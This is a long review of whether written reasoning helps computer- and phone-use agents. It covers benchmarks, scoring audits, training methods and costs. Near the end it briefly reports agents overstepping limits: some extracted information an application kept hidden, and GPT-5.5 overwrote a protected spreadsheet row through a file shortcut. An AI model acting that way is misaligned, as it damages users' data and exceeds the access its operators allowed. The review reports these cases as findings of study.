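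The version that never reasoned, in training or in use, had the highest web score in the table but completed less than half as many AndroidWorld tasks as the best version. The percentages fit a set of 115 tasks, of which it would have completed 14 and the best version 29. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller AndroidWorld differences, such as 21 tasks against 29, could be due to chance.

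A larger gap on AndroidWorld could also come from small differences adding up over a long task, so it doesn't prove that static scoring hid some of the benefit. If an agent needs ten correct actions in a row, raising its accuracy per step from 90% to 93% raises its success rate from 35% to 48%, even when each step is scored perfectly.

### Letting the agent keep its own history

Static benchmarks also replace the agent's history with the recorded one. An agent that reasons may have noted a price or a plan earlier, but the recorded history doesn't contain that note. Qu and colleagues reduced this problem with what they call semi-online evaluation. When the model's action matches the recorded one, its own action and reasoning go into the history for later steps. Otherwise, the recorded step goes in. The screens are still recordings, so the test doesn't need a running phone.

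If the missing history were what limited reasoning, thinking models should gain the most from this method. The table shows the average exact match, in per cent, across five datasets.

| Model | Ordinary static test | Semi-online test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, thinking | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, non-thinking | 59.4 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking | 55.0 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, non-thinking | 60.4 | 62.8 |

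The thinking models still trailed. The gap stayed at about 5.4 points for the larger model and grew from 4.9 to 8.2 for the smaller one.

Qu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning itself causes the losses, not a mismatched history. The results support the claim about history, but the semi-online test accepts only the recorded action, so it can't show whether the thinking models were choosing other valid actions. Its scores followed AndroidWorld results more closely than ordinary static scores did, although this comparison covered only six models.

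### Interactive tests make mistakes too

AndroidWorld and OSWorld check the result, so they accept any route to it, but the checks can be wrong. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks for websites, business software and desktops had scored as failures. Two language models judged every attempt, and two groups of people then reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed.

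Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong, with a margin of error from about 10% to 22%. In 16 cases the agent had completed the task, and in 7 the task was broken. Ten of the wrong verdicts came from the 57 attempts on OSWorld. In eight of those ten, OSWorld's checking scripts didn't recognise the agent's solution. One OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information.

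These figures depend on who is judging. On the 104 attempts that all four judges saw, the share of verdicts each judge considered wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. The audit looked only at attempts the benchmarks had marked as failures, so it can't measure how often a benchmark counts a failed attempt as a success. It also included no phone benchmark.

OSWorld also changes over time. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, one July update affected most of the benchmark's task instructions, and about 10% of the tasks rely on live data. This makes it risky to compare a reasoning agent's score with another agent's score from a year earlier. These changes matter less when researchers test both modes at the same time.

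If a checker wrongly failed the same share of successful attempts with and without reasoning, it would hide only a little of reasoning's benefit. Suppose it rejects one successful attempt in ten. An agent that really completes 50% of tasks then scores 45%, and one that completes 40% scores 36%, so a ten-point difference becomes nine. The checker would hide more of the benefit if it rejected a larger share of the reasoning agent's correct solutions, perhaps because they were less conventional. The audit didn't compare agents with and without reasoning.

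It did find out why agents failed in the 122 cases where the verdict was right. In 39% of them, the agent stopped too early, didn't check its work properly or didn't notice that an action had no effect. Planning errors accounted for 35%, and errors in carrying out a plan, including clicking in the wrong place, for 14%. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

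Static benchmarks don't test whether an agent notices a failed click, so they miss any help reasoning gives in noticing one. But the audited agents, including the one that clicked 27 times, wrote out their reasoning at each step, so reasoning doesn't guarantee that an agent will notice.

### How much of the deficit can scoring explain?

The answer differs between benchmarks. ScreenSpot has one target for each instruction, so alternative routes hardly matter. Zhang, Gao and Xu found that nearly all of the ScreenSpot cases lost through reasoning had wrong coordinates, which makes them real failures of grounding.

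On AndroidControl, correcting the cases that Claude lost would add 1.6 to 2.5 points to the effect of reasoning. If other models were affected to the same degree, this would cancel most of the losses of 0.5 to 3.2 points that Qu and colleagues measured with high-level instructions. The same correction would leave most of the 13.8 points that one model lost on GUI-Odyssey. The correction could be larger on that dataset because its tasks span several apps and may allow more alternative routes, but nobody has reviewed those errors by hand.

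Faulty checks that reject valid routes can't explain the losses on AndroidWorld, where Qwen3-VL-4B completed fewer tasks with reasoning under all three agent designs, by an average of 14 percentage points. To cause that drop, the checks would have to wrongly reject about one in seven of all its attempts with reasoning while accepting similar attempts without it. The model's repetitive reasoning is a more likely cause.

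## How can a model be built to reason and still click accurately?

Developers can assign the clicking to a separate model that never receives the reasoning, or train one model to do both. Both approaches have produced capable agents. The best evidence that a single model can benefit from its own reasoning comes from *GUI-Libra*, whose smallest model did much better on phone tasks when trained to reason.

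### One model to plan and another to click

*Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (Gou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) splits reasoning and clicking between two models in a framework called SeeAct-V. A general vision-language model, the planner, reads the screenshot, reasons about the task and describes its target in words, such as "the heart button under the Pokémon shirt". A second model, UGround, takes the screenshot and the description and outputs pixel coordinates.

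Let o be the screenshot, z the planner's reasoning and d its description of the target. UGround chooses the coordinates g from

p(g | o, d)

This expression does not include the reasoning z, so the planner can reason at any length without affecting the model that clicks. Gou and colleagues designed their system so that agents would not need accessibility trees or web page code, but it also separates long reasoning from the prediction of coordinates.

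UGround was trained on 10 million screen elements, most of them from web pages, because a page's code gives the exact position of every element. The training descriptions refer to an element's appearance, position or function, since a planner may describe an element in any of these ways.

On ScreenSpot, GPT-4o hit only 18.3% of targets when it had to give the coordinates itself. The table shows the percentage accuracy of four versions of UGround, first with ScreenSpot's own instructions and then with descriptions GPT-4o wrote from them.

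| Version | ScreenSpot's instructions | GPT-4o's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| UGround | 73.3 | 81.4 |
| UGround-V1-2B | 77.7 | 81.5 |
| UGround-V1-7B | 86.3 | 84.0 |
| UGround-V1-72B | 89.4 | 84.5 |

The planner's descriptions raised the accuracy of the two weaker versions and lowered that of the two stronger ones. GPT-4o can turn a terse instruction such as "close" into a description of the X in the corner. The stronger versions probably didn't need this help, and they lost accuracy whenever GPT-4o described the wrong element. The main weakness of the design is that UGround relies only on the description to find the element, so it can't correct the error when the planner misreads the screen.

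Yang and colleagues tested UGround-V1-7B with several planners on AndroidWorld. The agent completed 42.6% of tasks with GPT-4o as its planner and 48.7% with GPT-5. But adding UGround to GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, an open model that reasons at length, raised its success rate only from 18.3% to 20.9%, about three more tasks. Inaccurate clicks were probably not that model's main problem.

### Training one model on written reasoning

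Developers who want a single model usually put reasoning into its training data. Aguvis, an early example, learned from thoughts that GPT-4o had written. According to Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o received the instruction, the earlier actions and the recorded action, and wrote a brief thought to go with that action. The thoughts average 56 or 85 tokens per step, depending on the version of the data.

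UI-TARS, from 2025, had more elaborate training. *ScienceBoard* (2025) lists slow, deliberate reasoning among the model's main features, along with repeated training on records of its own runs that include reflection. A final stage, direct preference optimisation, trained the model to prefer the better of two answers. Dong and colleagues' tests still found mismatches between its thoughts and its actions.

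Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, made more use of mistakes. They collected 22,625 recordings of people carrying out computer tasks, and didn't require every step to be correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then prepared the recordings for training in three roles:

- As a reflector, it compared the screenshots before and after each action and flagged steps that were wrong or unnecessary.
- As a generator, it wrote reasoning for each step that recalled what had happened, noted any earlier mistake and planned what to do next. A red marker and an enlarged crop showed it where the person had clicked.
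- As a summarizer, it rewrote vague goals and rated the recording.

The model can learn to recover from errors without learning to make them. It isn't trained to imitate the flagged steps, but it is trained on the steps that follow, where the reasoning identifies the mistake and the action corrects it.

The largest OpenCUA model, with 72 billion parameters, completed 45.0% of the tasks in a revised version of OSWorld, the best result for an open model at the time. It also found 60.8% of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro, so training on long reasoning did not prevent it from clicking accurately.

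An early version trained on actions alone completed only 4.4% of OSWorld tasks. Comparing it with the final version exaggerates the effect of reasoning, because the final recipe also added earlier screenshots to the input and used other kinds of training data. Wang and colleagues report that reflection was an important source of the improvement, based on experiments that removed one component at a time.

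For both Aguvis and OpenCUA, the model that wrote the reasoning had already been given the recorded action. The examples that Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit used have the same weakness.

### Giving the coordinates more weight

For *GUI-Libra*, Yang and colleagues took recorded phone and web tasks from existing datasets and used a language model to write longer reasoning for each step. The model could choose a different action from the recorded one if there was a good enough reason.

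They then removed steps where the reasoning might not match the recording. Qwen3-VL-8B attempted each step ten times, and they dropped the step if fewer than three attempts matched the recorded action. A larger model drew a box around the element named in the new text, and they kept the step only if the recorded click fell inside the box. About 81,000 of 170,000 steps remained. The first check probably removed some steps that were correct but difficult.

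Their training method, action-aware fine-tuning, changes ordinary imitation in two ways. Each step appears twice in the training data, once with its reasoning and once with only the action. The training loss also gives extra weight to the tokens that determine what the agent does:

L = −[log π(c | x) + α_a log π(a | x, c) + α_g log π(g | x, c, a)] / (|c| + α_a|a| + α_g|g|)

Here x is the input, c the reasoning, a the action without its coordinates, and g the coordinates. |c|, |a| and |g| are lengths in tokens. Yang and colleagues set α_a to 2 and α_g to 4. Setting both to 1 gives ordinary imitation, and making both very large has nearly the same effect as leaving out the reasoning.

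Suppose an answer has 210 tokens of reasoning, 30 of action and 10 of coordinates. The table shows each part's share of the total weight.

| Part of the answer | Ordinary training | Weights of 2 and 4 | Weights of 2 and 4, copy without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 84% | 68% | 0% |
| Action | 12% | 19% | 60% |
| Coordinates | 4% | 13% | 40% |

The weights triple the coordinates' share, from 10/250 to 40/310. The second copy of each step, which leaves out the reasoning, raises that share much further, so it may improve click accuracy more than the weights do.

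Reinforcement learning follows. An attempt earns the main reward only if the type of action, any typed text and the click are all right. Since a valid action may not match the recording, Yang and colleagues soften the penalty for a mismatch, multiplying it by

λ = min(λ_0 + κp, 1)

where p is the share of the model's attempts at that step that matched the recorded action, and λ_0 and κ are constants. If both constants were 0.5, a mismatch would get 63% of the usual penalty when a quarter of the attempts matched, and 88% when three quarters did. The idea is that a mismatch is more likely to be a real mistake when the model usually agrees with the recording. With this change, the 4-billion-parameter model completed 42.6% of AndroidWorld tasks instead of 39.1%, a difference of only four tasks.

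### Do the thoughts earn the gain?

The table shows percentage success rates on AndroidWorld. In the middle column, the original model ran with an extra component that summarized each step.

| Model | Before training | Before training, with summaries | After *GUI-Libra* training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.5 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.8 | 15.7 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 27.0 | 36.5 | 42.6 |
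| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.4 | 39.1 | 42.6 |

All four models improved, and the two Qwen3-VL models matched GPT-4o and UGround. Training also raised Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate on websites, from 15.3% to 26.6% on WebArena-Lite-v2, a set of locally run sites, and from 19.3% to 28.0% on live sites.

However, training accounts for only part of the improvement from 30.4% to 42.6%. Summaries alone brought Qwen3-VL-8B to 39.1% without any training, so much of what it lacked may have been a good record of its progress. Qu and colleagues list the same model at 47.6% on AndroidWorld without thinking, which is higher than its score here after training. The two groups' set-ups evidently differ, and Yang and colleagues allowed only 20 steps per task.

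Their experiments with the 3-billion-parameter model show which parts of the training mattered. Each row except the last adds something to the row above.

| Training | AndroidWorld success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5% |
| Imitation of reasoning and actions | 5.2% |
| Second copy of each step, without reasoning | 11.3% |
| Heavier weights on actions and coordinates | 13.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.2% |
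| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, all without reasoning | 12.2% |

The heavier weights added only about two tasks, and reinforcement learning brought the largest improvement. When Yang and colleagues skipped the action-aware stage and used reinforcement learning after ordinary imitation, the model still reached 20.9%.

As the last row shows, training raised the success rate by 8.7 points without reasoning, compared with 21.7 points with it. Thoughts account for more than half of this model's gain. The version without reasoning still wrote a short description of each action, so the difference reflects the benefit of longer thoughts.

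Part of that benefit may come from training to reason. When both models answered without reasoning first, the one trained to reason completed seven more tasks than the one that wasn't. The difference could be chance, but Lu and colleagues found a similar result in grounding.

Yang and colleagues ran this comparison only on their smallest model, so it doesn't show how much the thoughts contribute to the larger models' gains. They suspect the Qwen3-VL models improved less on recorded tasks because their developers had already trained them heavily on reasoning.

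All of this training used recorded steps. Some newer open agents also use online reinforcement learning, in which they learn while operating a computer. *CUA-Master* (2026) cites one of them, EvoCUA-1.5, which applies this method to tasks with many steps.

### Mixing in practice at clicking

Reinforcement learning on whole tasks can also make clicks less accurate. In *History-Aware Reasoning for GUI Agents*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that training a 3-billion-parameter model only on multi-step reasoning lowered its ScreenSpot accuracy from 81.9% to 69.5%.

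Their full method raised it to 83.3%. They first collect steps that the model gets wrong, and a larger model writes up to three pieces of advice about each mistake. The model then reads its wrong answer and the advice, explains what went wrong and tries again. Its reward is

r = r_format × (r_action + 0.2 × r_memory)

where r_format is 1 if the answer has the right format and 0 otherwise, r_action scores the action, and r_memory is 1 if the reasoning makes use of earlier steps. In a second round, the model trains without the advice, on a mixture of these difficult steps and 15,000 grounding examples.

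Wang and colleagues plausibly credit the grounding examples with keeping the model's clicks accurate. But the version that fell to 69.5% also lacked the advice and the memory reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those examples.

Yang and colleagues tested such a mixture separately by adding 20,000 grounding examples to their reinforcement learning. The accuracy figures are percentages, first without the examples and then with them.

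| Test | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-v2 (grounding) | 92.3 → 94.6 | 90.7 → 94.8 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (grounding) | 54.3 → 61.4 | 54.1 → 59.9 |
| MM-Mind2Web (next action on a website) | 49.1 → 43.9 | 50.3 → 49.5 |
| AndroidControl, high-level (next action on a phone) | 59.8 → 61.3 | 65.6 → 61.7 |

Clicks became more accurate, but in three of the four comparisons the models became worse at the next step of a task. A developer who looked only at grounding scores would have chosen the mixture, even though it may produce a less capable agent.

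### Rewarding thoughts of the right length

Another option is to let the model think, but only briefly when all it has to do is find something. Lian, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *UI-AGILE*, do this with an extra reward on grounding examples:

R_think = 1[R_grounding > 0] × (R_length + R_bonus)

The first factor is 1 if the click lands inside the target and 0 otherwise, so a thought of the ideal length earns nothing if the click misses. R_bonus rewards a complete thought, for example one that ends with proper punctuation. R_length is 1 within an ideal range and falls smoothly to 0 for thoughts that are much shorter or longer. Above the ideal range, it is

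R_length = ½ [1 + cos(π (L − L_ideal) / (L_max − L_ideal))]

where L is the length of the thought, L_ideal the top of the ideal range and L_max the length at which the reward reaches zero. If L_ideal were 60 tokens and L_max 140, a thought of 80 tokens would earn 0.85 and one of 100 tokens 0.5. On examples of other actions, such as typing, the model can think for as long as it likes.

Lian and colleagues compared the length reward with unrestricted thinking and no thinking in a 3-billion-parameter model. Unrestricted thinking gave the best AndroidControl results, though those with the length reward were similar. It also gave the least accurate clicks, and training took 1.7 times as long as with the length reward. The model without thinking clicked slightly more accurately than the one trained with the length reward but did much worse on AndroidControl.

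The AndroidControl result contrasts with Qu and colleagues' tests, in which thinking mode lowered most models' scores on that benchmark. Lian and colleagues trained each version to answer in its own way, whereas Qu and colleagues compared existing models. Whether reasoning helps on recorded screens may therefore depend on how a model learned to use it.

Much of *UI-AGILE*'s accuracy comes from other parts of the method. One gives a higher reward for clicks near the centre of the target. Another crops the screenshot when all of the model's attempts miss, then lets it try again. After training, the agent can also split a large screenshot into four overlapping parts, find a candidate in each and have a vision-language model choose among them. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 44.0% to 48.7%. One of the four candidates was correct in 59.2% of cases, so the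 vision-language model failed to choose an available correct candidate in more than 10% of all cases.

### Naming the elements before thinking

A model can also write down where the important elements are before it starts to reason. This gives it something like the object names in a text world. The model can then refer to the listed elements as it reasons and reuse their positions when it acts.

*BTL-UI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to list up to five relevant regions of the screen, then think, then act. To make the training data, a program identifies all the elements on a screenshot, and a 32-billion-parameter model selects those that matter for the task. During reinforcement learning, the agent earns one reward for finding a relevant region and another for a completely correct action.

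On AndroidControl's high-level instructions, the 7-billion-parameter model got 65.4% of steps right after reinforcement learning without the lists and 69.2% with them. Its accuracy in placing clicks rose from 71.3% to 76.9%, while its accuracy in choosing the type of action rose only from 86.2% to 88.2%. The lists therefore seem to have helped mainly with finding the target, as intended. The model reasoned in both versions, so this comparison doesn't show whether the reasoning itself helped.

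The lists make answers longer, a drawback that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A much larger model generated the lists, so some of the improvement may come from information about the screens that it supplied.

UILoop, the method of Li and colleagues, also rewards the agent for describing what each element does:

r = r_format + 4 × r_loc × r_lin + 5 × 1[r_loc × r_lin > 0.5] × r_lev

Here r_loc scores the positions, r_lin the descriptions and r_lev how the agent uses the elements. If an agent scores 0.9 for positions and 0.5 for descriptions, the product is 0.45, and even a perfect action earns nothing from the last term. Raising the description score to 0.6 brings the product to 0.54 and makes the full reward available.

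The position score is lenient because it compares the error with the screen's diagonal. On a screen of 1,280 by 800 pixels, a position 100 pixels from the target still scores 0.93, although a click there would miss most buttons. Precise clicking therefore has to come from the last term, which requires the correct point.

Training raised the score of Li and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model for locating important elements from 46.8 to 86.4 out of 100. Its score for describing what those elements do rose less, from 27.5 to 49.3. The trained model can find most of the elements it needs but often describes them poorly.

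The published scores don't show which of these training methods produces the most accurate clicks. The table gives the ScreenSpot-Pro scores, in per cent, that each group reports for the same starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Method | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| *UI-AGILE* | 24.5 | 44.0 |
| *BTL-UI* | 29.0 | 33.7 |
| UILoop | 17.4 | 31.8 |

The starting scores differ by almost 12 points, so differences in testing could explain much of the gap between the final scores. All three groups also relied on static benchmarks. *GUI-Libra* has stronger evidence that its agents can finish tasks, because Yang and colleagues tested them on running phones and websites.

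## How much reasoning is worth its cost?

Reasoning takes time and money, because a model writes it one token at a time and developers pay for every token. On short phone tasks, thinking mode made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write at least three times as much text, but often raised its score by only a few points or not at all. Extra reasoning has helped more on desktop tasks that take a person more than an hour. Claude Opus 5 completed about 38% of such tasks at its highest effort setting and about 21% at its lowest. But agents do part of the desktop work through code, so the desktop results are weak evidence about reasoning over pictures.

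### What thinking costs on a phone

Zhang, Gao and Xu counted the tokens that Claude wrote with thinking off and on. Thinking multiplied its output by 3.1 to 4.1 on AndroidControl and AndroidWorld, and by 5 to 14.8 on ScreenSpot, where the model only has to locate a target and the increase depended on the answer format. The 14.8-fold increase brought no benefit, since Claude missed about 97% of the targets in that format either way.

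The ratios on ScreenSpot are high partly because answers without reasoning are so short. Output averaged 37.6 tokens without thinking and 238.5 with it. Claude also summarized its reasoning in its final answers, which a stricter prompt could have prevented.

Reasoning raises the cost of a step by a smaller proportion than it raises the output, because the agent's reading of the screen and its history is also charged at every step. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* gives prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. If a step involves reading 3,000 tokens and writing 100, or 400 with reasoning, it costs 1.75 cents without reasoning and 2.5 cents with it, so quadrupling the output raises the cost by 43%. The time per step grows by a larger proportion than the cost, because models read much faster than they write.

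Whether the extra cost is worth paying depends on the value of the task. Let p_0 and p_1 be the success rates without and with reasoning, c_0 and c_1 the costs of an attempt, and V the value of a completed task to the user. Reasoning pays for itself if

(p_1 − p_0) × V > c_1 − c_0

In a 20-step task at the costs above, reasoning adds 15 cents. Claude's largest gain on AndroidWorld was 9.5 percentage points, which would justify that cost if a completed task were worth more than about $1.58. With a gain of one point, the task would have to be worth more than $15. If reasoning lowers the success rate, as it did for several models on phones, it isn't worthwhile at any V. The formula leaves out the user's waiting time and any damage from failed attempts.

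### Capping the reasoning

A developer can also limit the length of the model's reasoning. Zhang, Gao and Xu tested this on AndroidControl with GLM-4.6V, an open vision-language model. The table shows the percentage of actions that were entirely correct and the percentage that were at least of the correct type.

| Maximum reasoning tokens | Whole action | Type of action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.32 | 76.83 |
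| 128 | 71.55 | 77.81 |
| 256 | 71.00 | 77.65 |
| 512 | 70.38 | 77.12 |
| 1,024 | 70.33 | 76.98 |
| No limit | 70.41 | 76.90 |

Limiting reasoning to 128 tokens worked best, adding 1.2 points, or about one more correct step in 80. With limits of 512 tokens or more, reasoning added less than a tenth of a point. The researchers suggest that longer reasoning is noisier and may distract the model.

These differences are too small to support a general rule. The study reports no margins of error, and picking the best of five limits after seeing the results tends to exaggerate that limit's advantage. The model also received a low-level instruction for each step, which left it little to work out, so a limit of 128 tokens might be too low for an agent that has to plan a whole task. The table does show that this model gained almost nothing from unlimited reasoning on easy steps.

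### Reasoning only when it helps

An agent could save more by reasoning only on the tasks that need it. Claude's AndroidWorld results with set-of-mark screenshots give an idea of how much. It completed 54.3% of tasks in both modes, 10.4% only with reasoning and 0.9% only without. A perfect switch would turn reasoning on for just the 10.4% and complete 65.6% of tasks, slightly more than reasoning every time. If all tasks were equally long, its output would be

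1 + 0.104 × (4.14 − 1) = 1.33

times that of the agent without reasoning, instead of 4.14 times.

No agent can identify those tasks in advance. A more realistic plan is to try each task without reasoning and restart with reasoning if the attempt fails. That would reach the same success rate with 2.9 times the output, but only if the agent detected every failure and the failed attempts did no harm.

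Mehrotra, Bonthu and colleagues (2025), in *iSHIFT*, built a phone agent that chooses between a fast and a slow path at each step. It works as follows:

- The model reads the screenshot and the instruction, then thinks without writing words. It feeds its internal state back in as the next input, a method called latent thinking.
- If it needs no further detail, for example to swipe, it outputs the action. This is the fast path.
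- Otherwise, it outputs a special token that calls a second image encoder. The encoder supplies finer visual detail, and the model then outputs the action. This is the slow path.

To teach the model when to switch, the researchers labelled every action that needs exact coordinates as slow and all others as fast. The agent does its latent thinking on both paths, so it learns when to look more closely rather than when to reason. This is a sensible use of the extra computation, because zooming in makes clicks more accurate, while written reasoning often makes them less accurate.

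On Android in the Wild, a static phone benchmark, iSHIFT got 76.3% of actions right with 2.5 billion parameters, close to the 76.9% that CogAgent scored with 18 billion. The comparison shows that a small model can do well, but it doesn't measure how much time iSHIFT saves by switching between its fast and slow paths. That saving can't be large on tasks that consist mostly of taps, because every tap takes the slow path.

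Mehrotra and colleagues describe two other fast-and-slow designs. In one, a separate controller chooses between the fast and slow paths, which adds delay and another component that can fail. In the other, a phone or computer agent on the slow path writes descriptions of icons and a summary of the interface before it acts. Writing this text takes time, and the agent's clicks depend on its quality. Latent thinking skips the writing but leaves developers no reasoning to read when the agent goes wrong.

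Some commercial models now decide for themselves whether and how much to reason. Claude Opus 4.8 does this on each request, guided by an effort level the user sets.

### Tasks that take more than an hour

Longer tasks give an agent more to reason about. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents 108 desktop tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent must read the company's rules, match emailed receipts to bank charges, find the employee's details in an earlier report and deal with an email that arrives while it is working.

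The benchmark has two scores. Binary accuracy is the percentage of tasks an agent completes in full. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed, and tasks average 27 checkpoints. The table shows results from June 2026, with every model at its highest effort setting.

| Model | Binary accuracy | Partial score | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 224,000 | $72 |
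| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 150,000 | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 37,000 | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 186,000 | $22 |

Going from GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.7 cost about $156 per additional completed task, and going from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 cost about $1,600. The second figure is rough because the two Opus models differed by only two or three tasks. Both figures are higher than the roughly $80 it would cost to have a person paid $50 an hour do the median task.

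The table compares different models, so it doesn't show how much reasoning itself helps. Sonnet 4.6 wrote five times as much as GPT-5.5 and completed fewer tasks. Output tokens also include commands and code, not just reasoning.

At the same effort setting, Opus 4.8 wrote 224,000 tokens per task instead of 260,000 when it could send several actions at once. It also looked at the screen about half as often, and its binary accuracy rose from 18.5% to 20.6%.

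### One model at several effort levels

A fairer test of reasoning compares effort settings on the same model. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a results page from a research partner on the benchmark, lists Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort, which cost $14.40 per task, and at maximum effort, which cost $22.30. Maximum effort raised the partial score from 33.9% to 41.5%, but binary accuracy fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task. With limits of 150 and 300 steps instead of 500, maximum effort also raised the partial score, by about six points, without completing more tasks.

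Yuan and colleagues similarly conclude from their own results that extra computation increases partial credit but not completion. Their comparison of GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 doesn't fit this conclusion well, because the partial score differs by only five points while binary accuracy rises by more than half. The later results for Claude Opus 5 don't fit it well either. Snorkel AI lists two results at each effort level without explaining how they differ. The table gives both, with the higher binary accuracy first.

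| Effort | Binary accuracy | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 22.3%, 18.8% | 54.9%, 59.1% |
| Medium | 33.0%, 25.3% | 64.9%, 60.5% |
| High | 36.9%, 29.0% | 68.9%, 63.8% |
| Extra high | 33.3%, 30.2% | 73.1%, 67.7% |
| Maximum | 44.3%, 31.4% | 77.7%, 68.3% |

If we average the two results at maximum effort, binary accuracy is 17 points higher than at low effort, and the partial score is 16 points higher. About half of the gain in binary accuracy occurs between low and medium effort. Binary accuracy hardly changes between medium and extra high, and the two results at maximum effort differ by 13 points, so the order of the upper levels is uncertain.

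This is good evidence that a strong model does better on long desktop work at a higher effort setting. It doesn't prove that longer reasoning is the cause, since the model may also take more steps or check its work more often.

The highest effort setting doesn't always give the best results. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reports that Opus 5 did slightly worse on two coding benchmarks at maximum effort than at the next level down, even though maximum effort cost more.

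Better models have also matched or beaten earlier results for less money or in less time. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 beat the best OSWorld 2.0 score of Claude Fable 5, an earlier model, at just over a third of the cost. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a partial score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of response times, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also notes that Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps. So the amount a model writes is a poor measure of how well it reasons.

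### When thinking longer doesn't help

Some failures on OSWorld 2.0 happen because the agent is slow. In a hotel booking task, an advertisement moves around the screen. The agent finds the ad's close button in the screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. More thinking before the click would lengthen the delay. Six of the 108 tasks have screens that change this way.

Reasoning is also an unreliable place to store facts over hundreds of steps. Yuan and colleagues found that agents lost details from early in a task when those details were kept only in compressed reasoning. In the expense task, the agent no longer had the exact amounts and attachments right by the time it submitted the claim.

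How an agent divides its effort may matter as much as the total. Across the models studied, locating things on the screen took up 15.5% of the activity, working out how tools behave 13.8%, and checking results 9.8%. Every model spent less than 7% on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. An agent that reasons at length about its next click can still submit a claim for the wrong amount if it doesn't review the finished claim.

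### Which score is which?

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 have risen quickly since June, but many published figures are partial scores. Epoch AI charts binary accuracy, while Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, ranks systems by partial score. Steel.dev lists 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73.0% for Simular's agent Sai, which completed only 28% of the tasks in full.

The two measures can rank systems differently. In Snorkel AI's results, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 has a partial score of 69.6%, which is lower than Sai's, but it completed 39% of the tasks, which is more than Sai did. A large gap between the measures is normal because an agent that misses one checkpoint fails the whole task. An agent with an independent 98% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would complete only 58% of tasks.

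Even scores on the same measure may not be comparable. OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra comes from a subset of tasks that work without internet access. Claude Fable 5.1 has a partial score of 77.9% and a binary accuracy of 41.7%, but according to Steel.dev, Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for that run.

On the original benchmark's short tasks, the best agents have little left to gain. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results for the revised version of OSWorld, lists success rates, with no partial credit, of 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 in August and 90.2% for the best complete system. Open models are close behind, with MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL at 82.0% in September, according to Steel.dev.

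Models have also become better at clicking. GPT-6 Astra found 92.7% of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 62% for the largest Qwen3-VL model a year earlier. This shows that a model that reasons as it works can also click very accurately, but not whether the reasoning helped, because OpenAI reports each model's best score across effort levels.

### Agents that go around the interface

High scores on desktop tasks might be weak evidence of how well an agent reasons over pictures, because the agent can often avoid them. For example, it can open a terminal and edit a spreadsheet file with a few lines of code instead of finding the right cell on the screen, which makes the task resemble a text world.

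Yuan and colleagues measured how often agents bypass the graphical interface on OSWorld 2.0. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct calls to software. Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on those and about the same on the graphical interface. Across several models, clicks made up 27% of all actions and terminal commands 25%. In about a third of 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the agent bypassed an interface that a user would have seen. In about 14% of the attempts, it extracted information that an application kept hidden.

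This objection applies even to scores on visual tasks. On tasks that require visual and spatial precision, GPT-5.5 had a higher partial score than Opus 4.7 (51.2% against 43.9%), although it used the screen much less. Part of its lead may come from writing code that produces the right layout. It could also be better at judging images, and one run per model isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

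Avoiding the screen has its own risks. GPT-5.5 failed a purchasing task because it took a shortcut, editing a spreadsheet's underlying file and overwriting a protected row. Opus 4.7 worked through the visible program and kept the row intact, but failed because it missed a message approving one of the purchases. Better reasoning might have prevented that oversight.

Some newer systems are designed to use both the graphical interface and the command line. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives one agent mouse and keyboard control along with a separate component that runs commands on the same computer. Such a system could score higher because it plans better, uses the screen better or does more work in the terminal.

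The objection is weaker for the original OSWorld tasks. Fable 5's 86.0% is in a category for models without a separate channel for code or an accessibility tree. Those agents work from the screen, though they may still be able to open a terminal window and type into it. The small model that Fan and colleagues tested also did better with thinking than without it when it could only click and type. The thinking version's lead was larger with text-based tools, so reasoning may help more when an agent can work partly in text.

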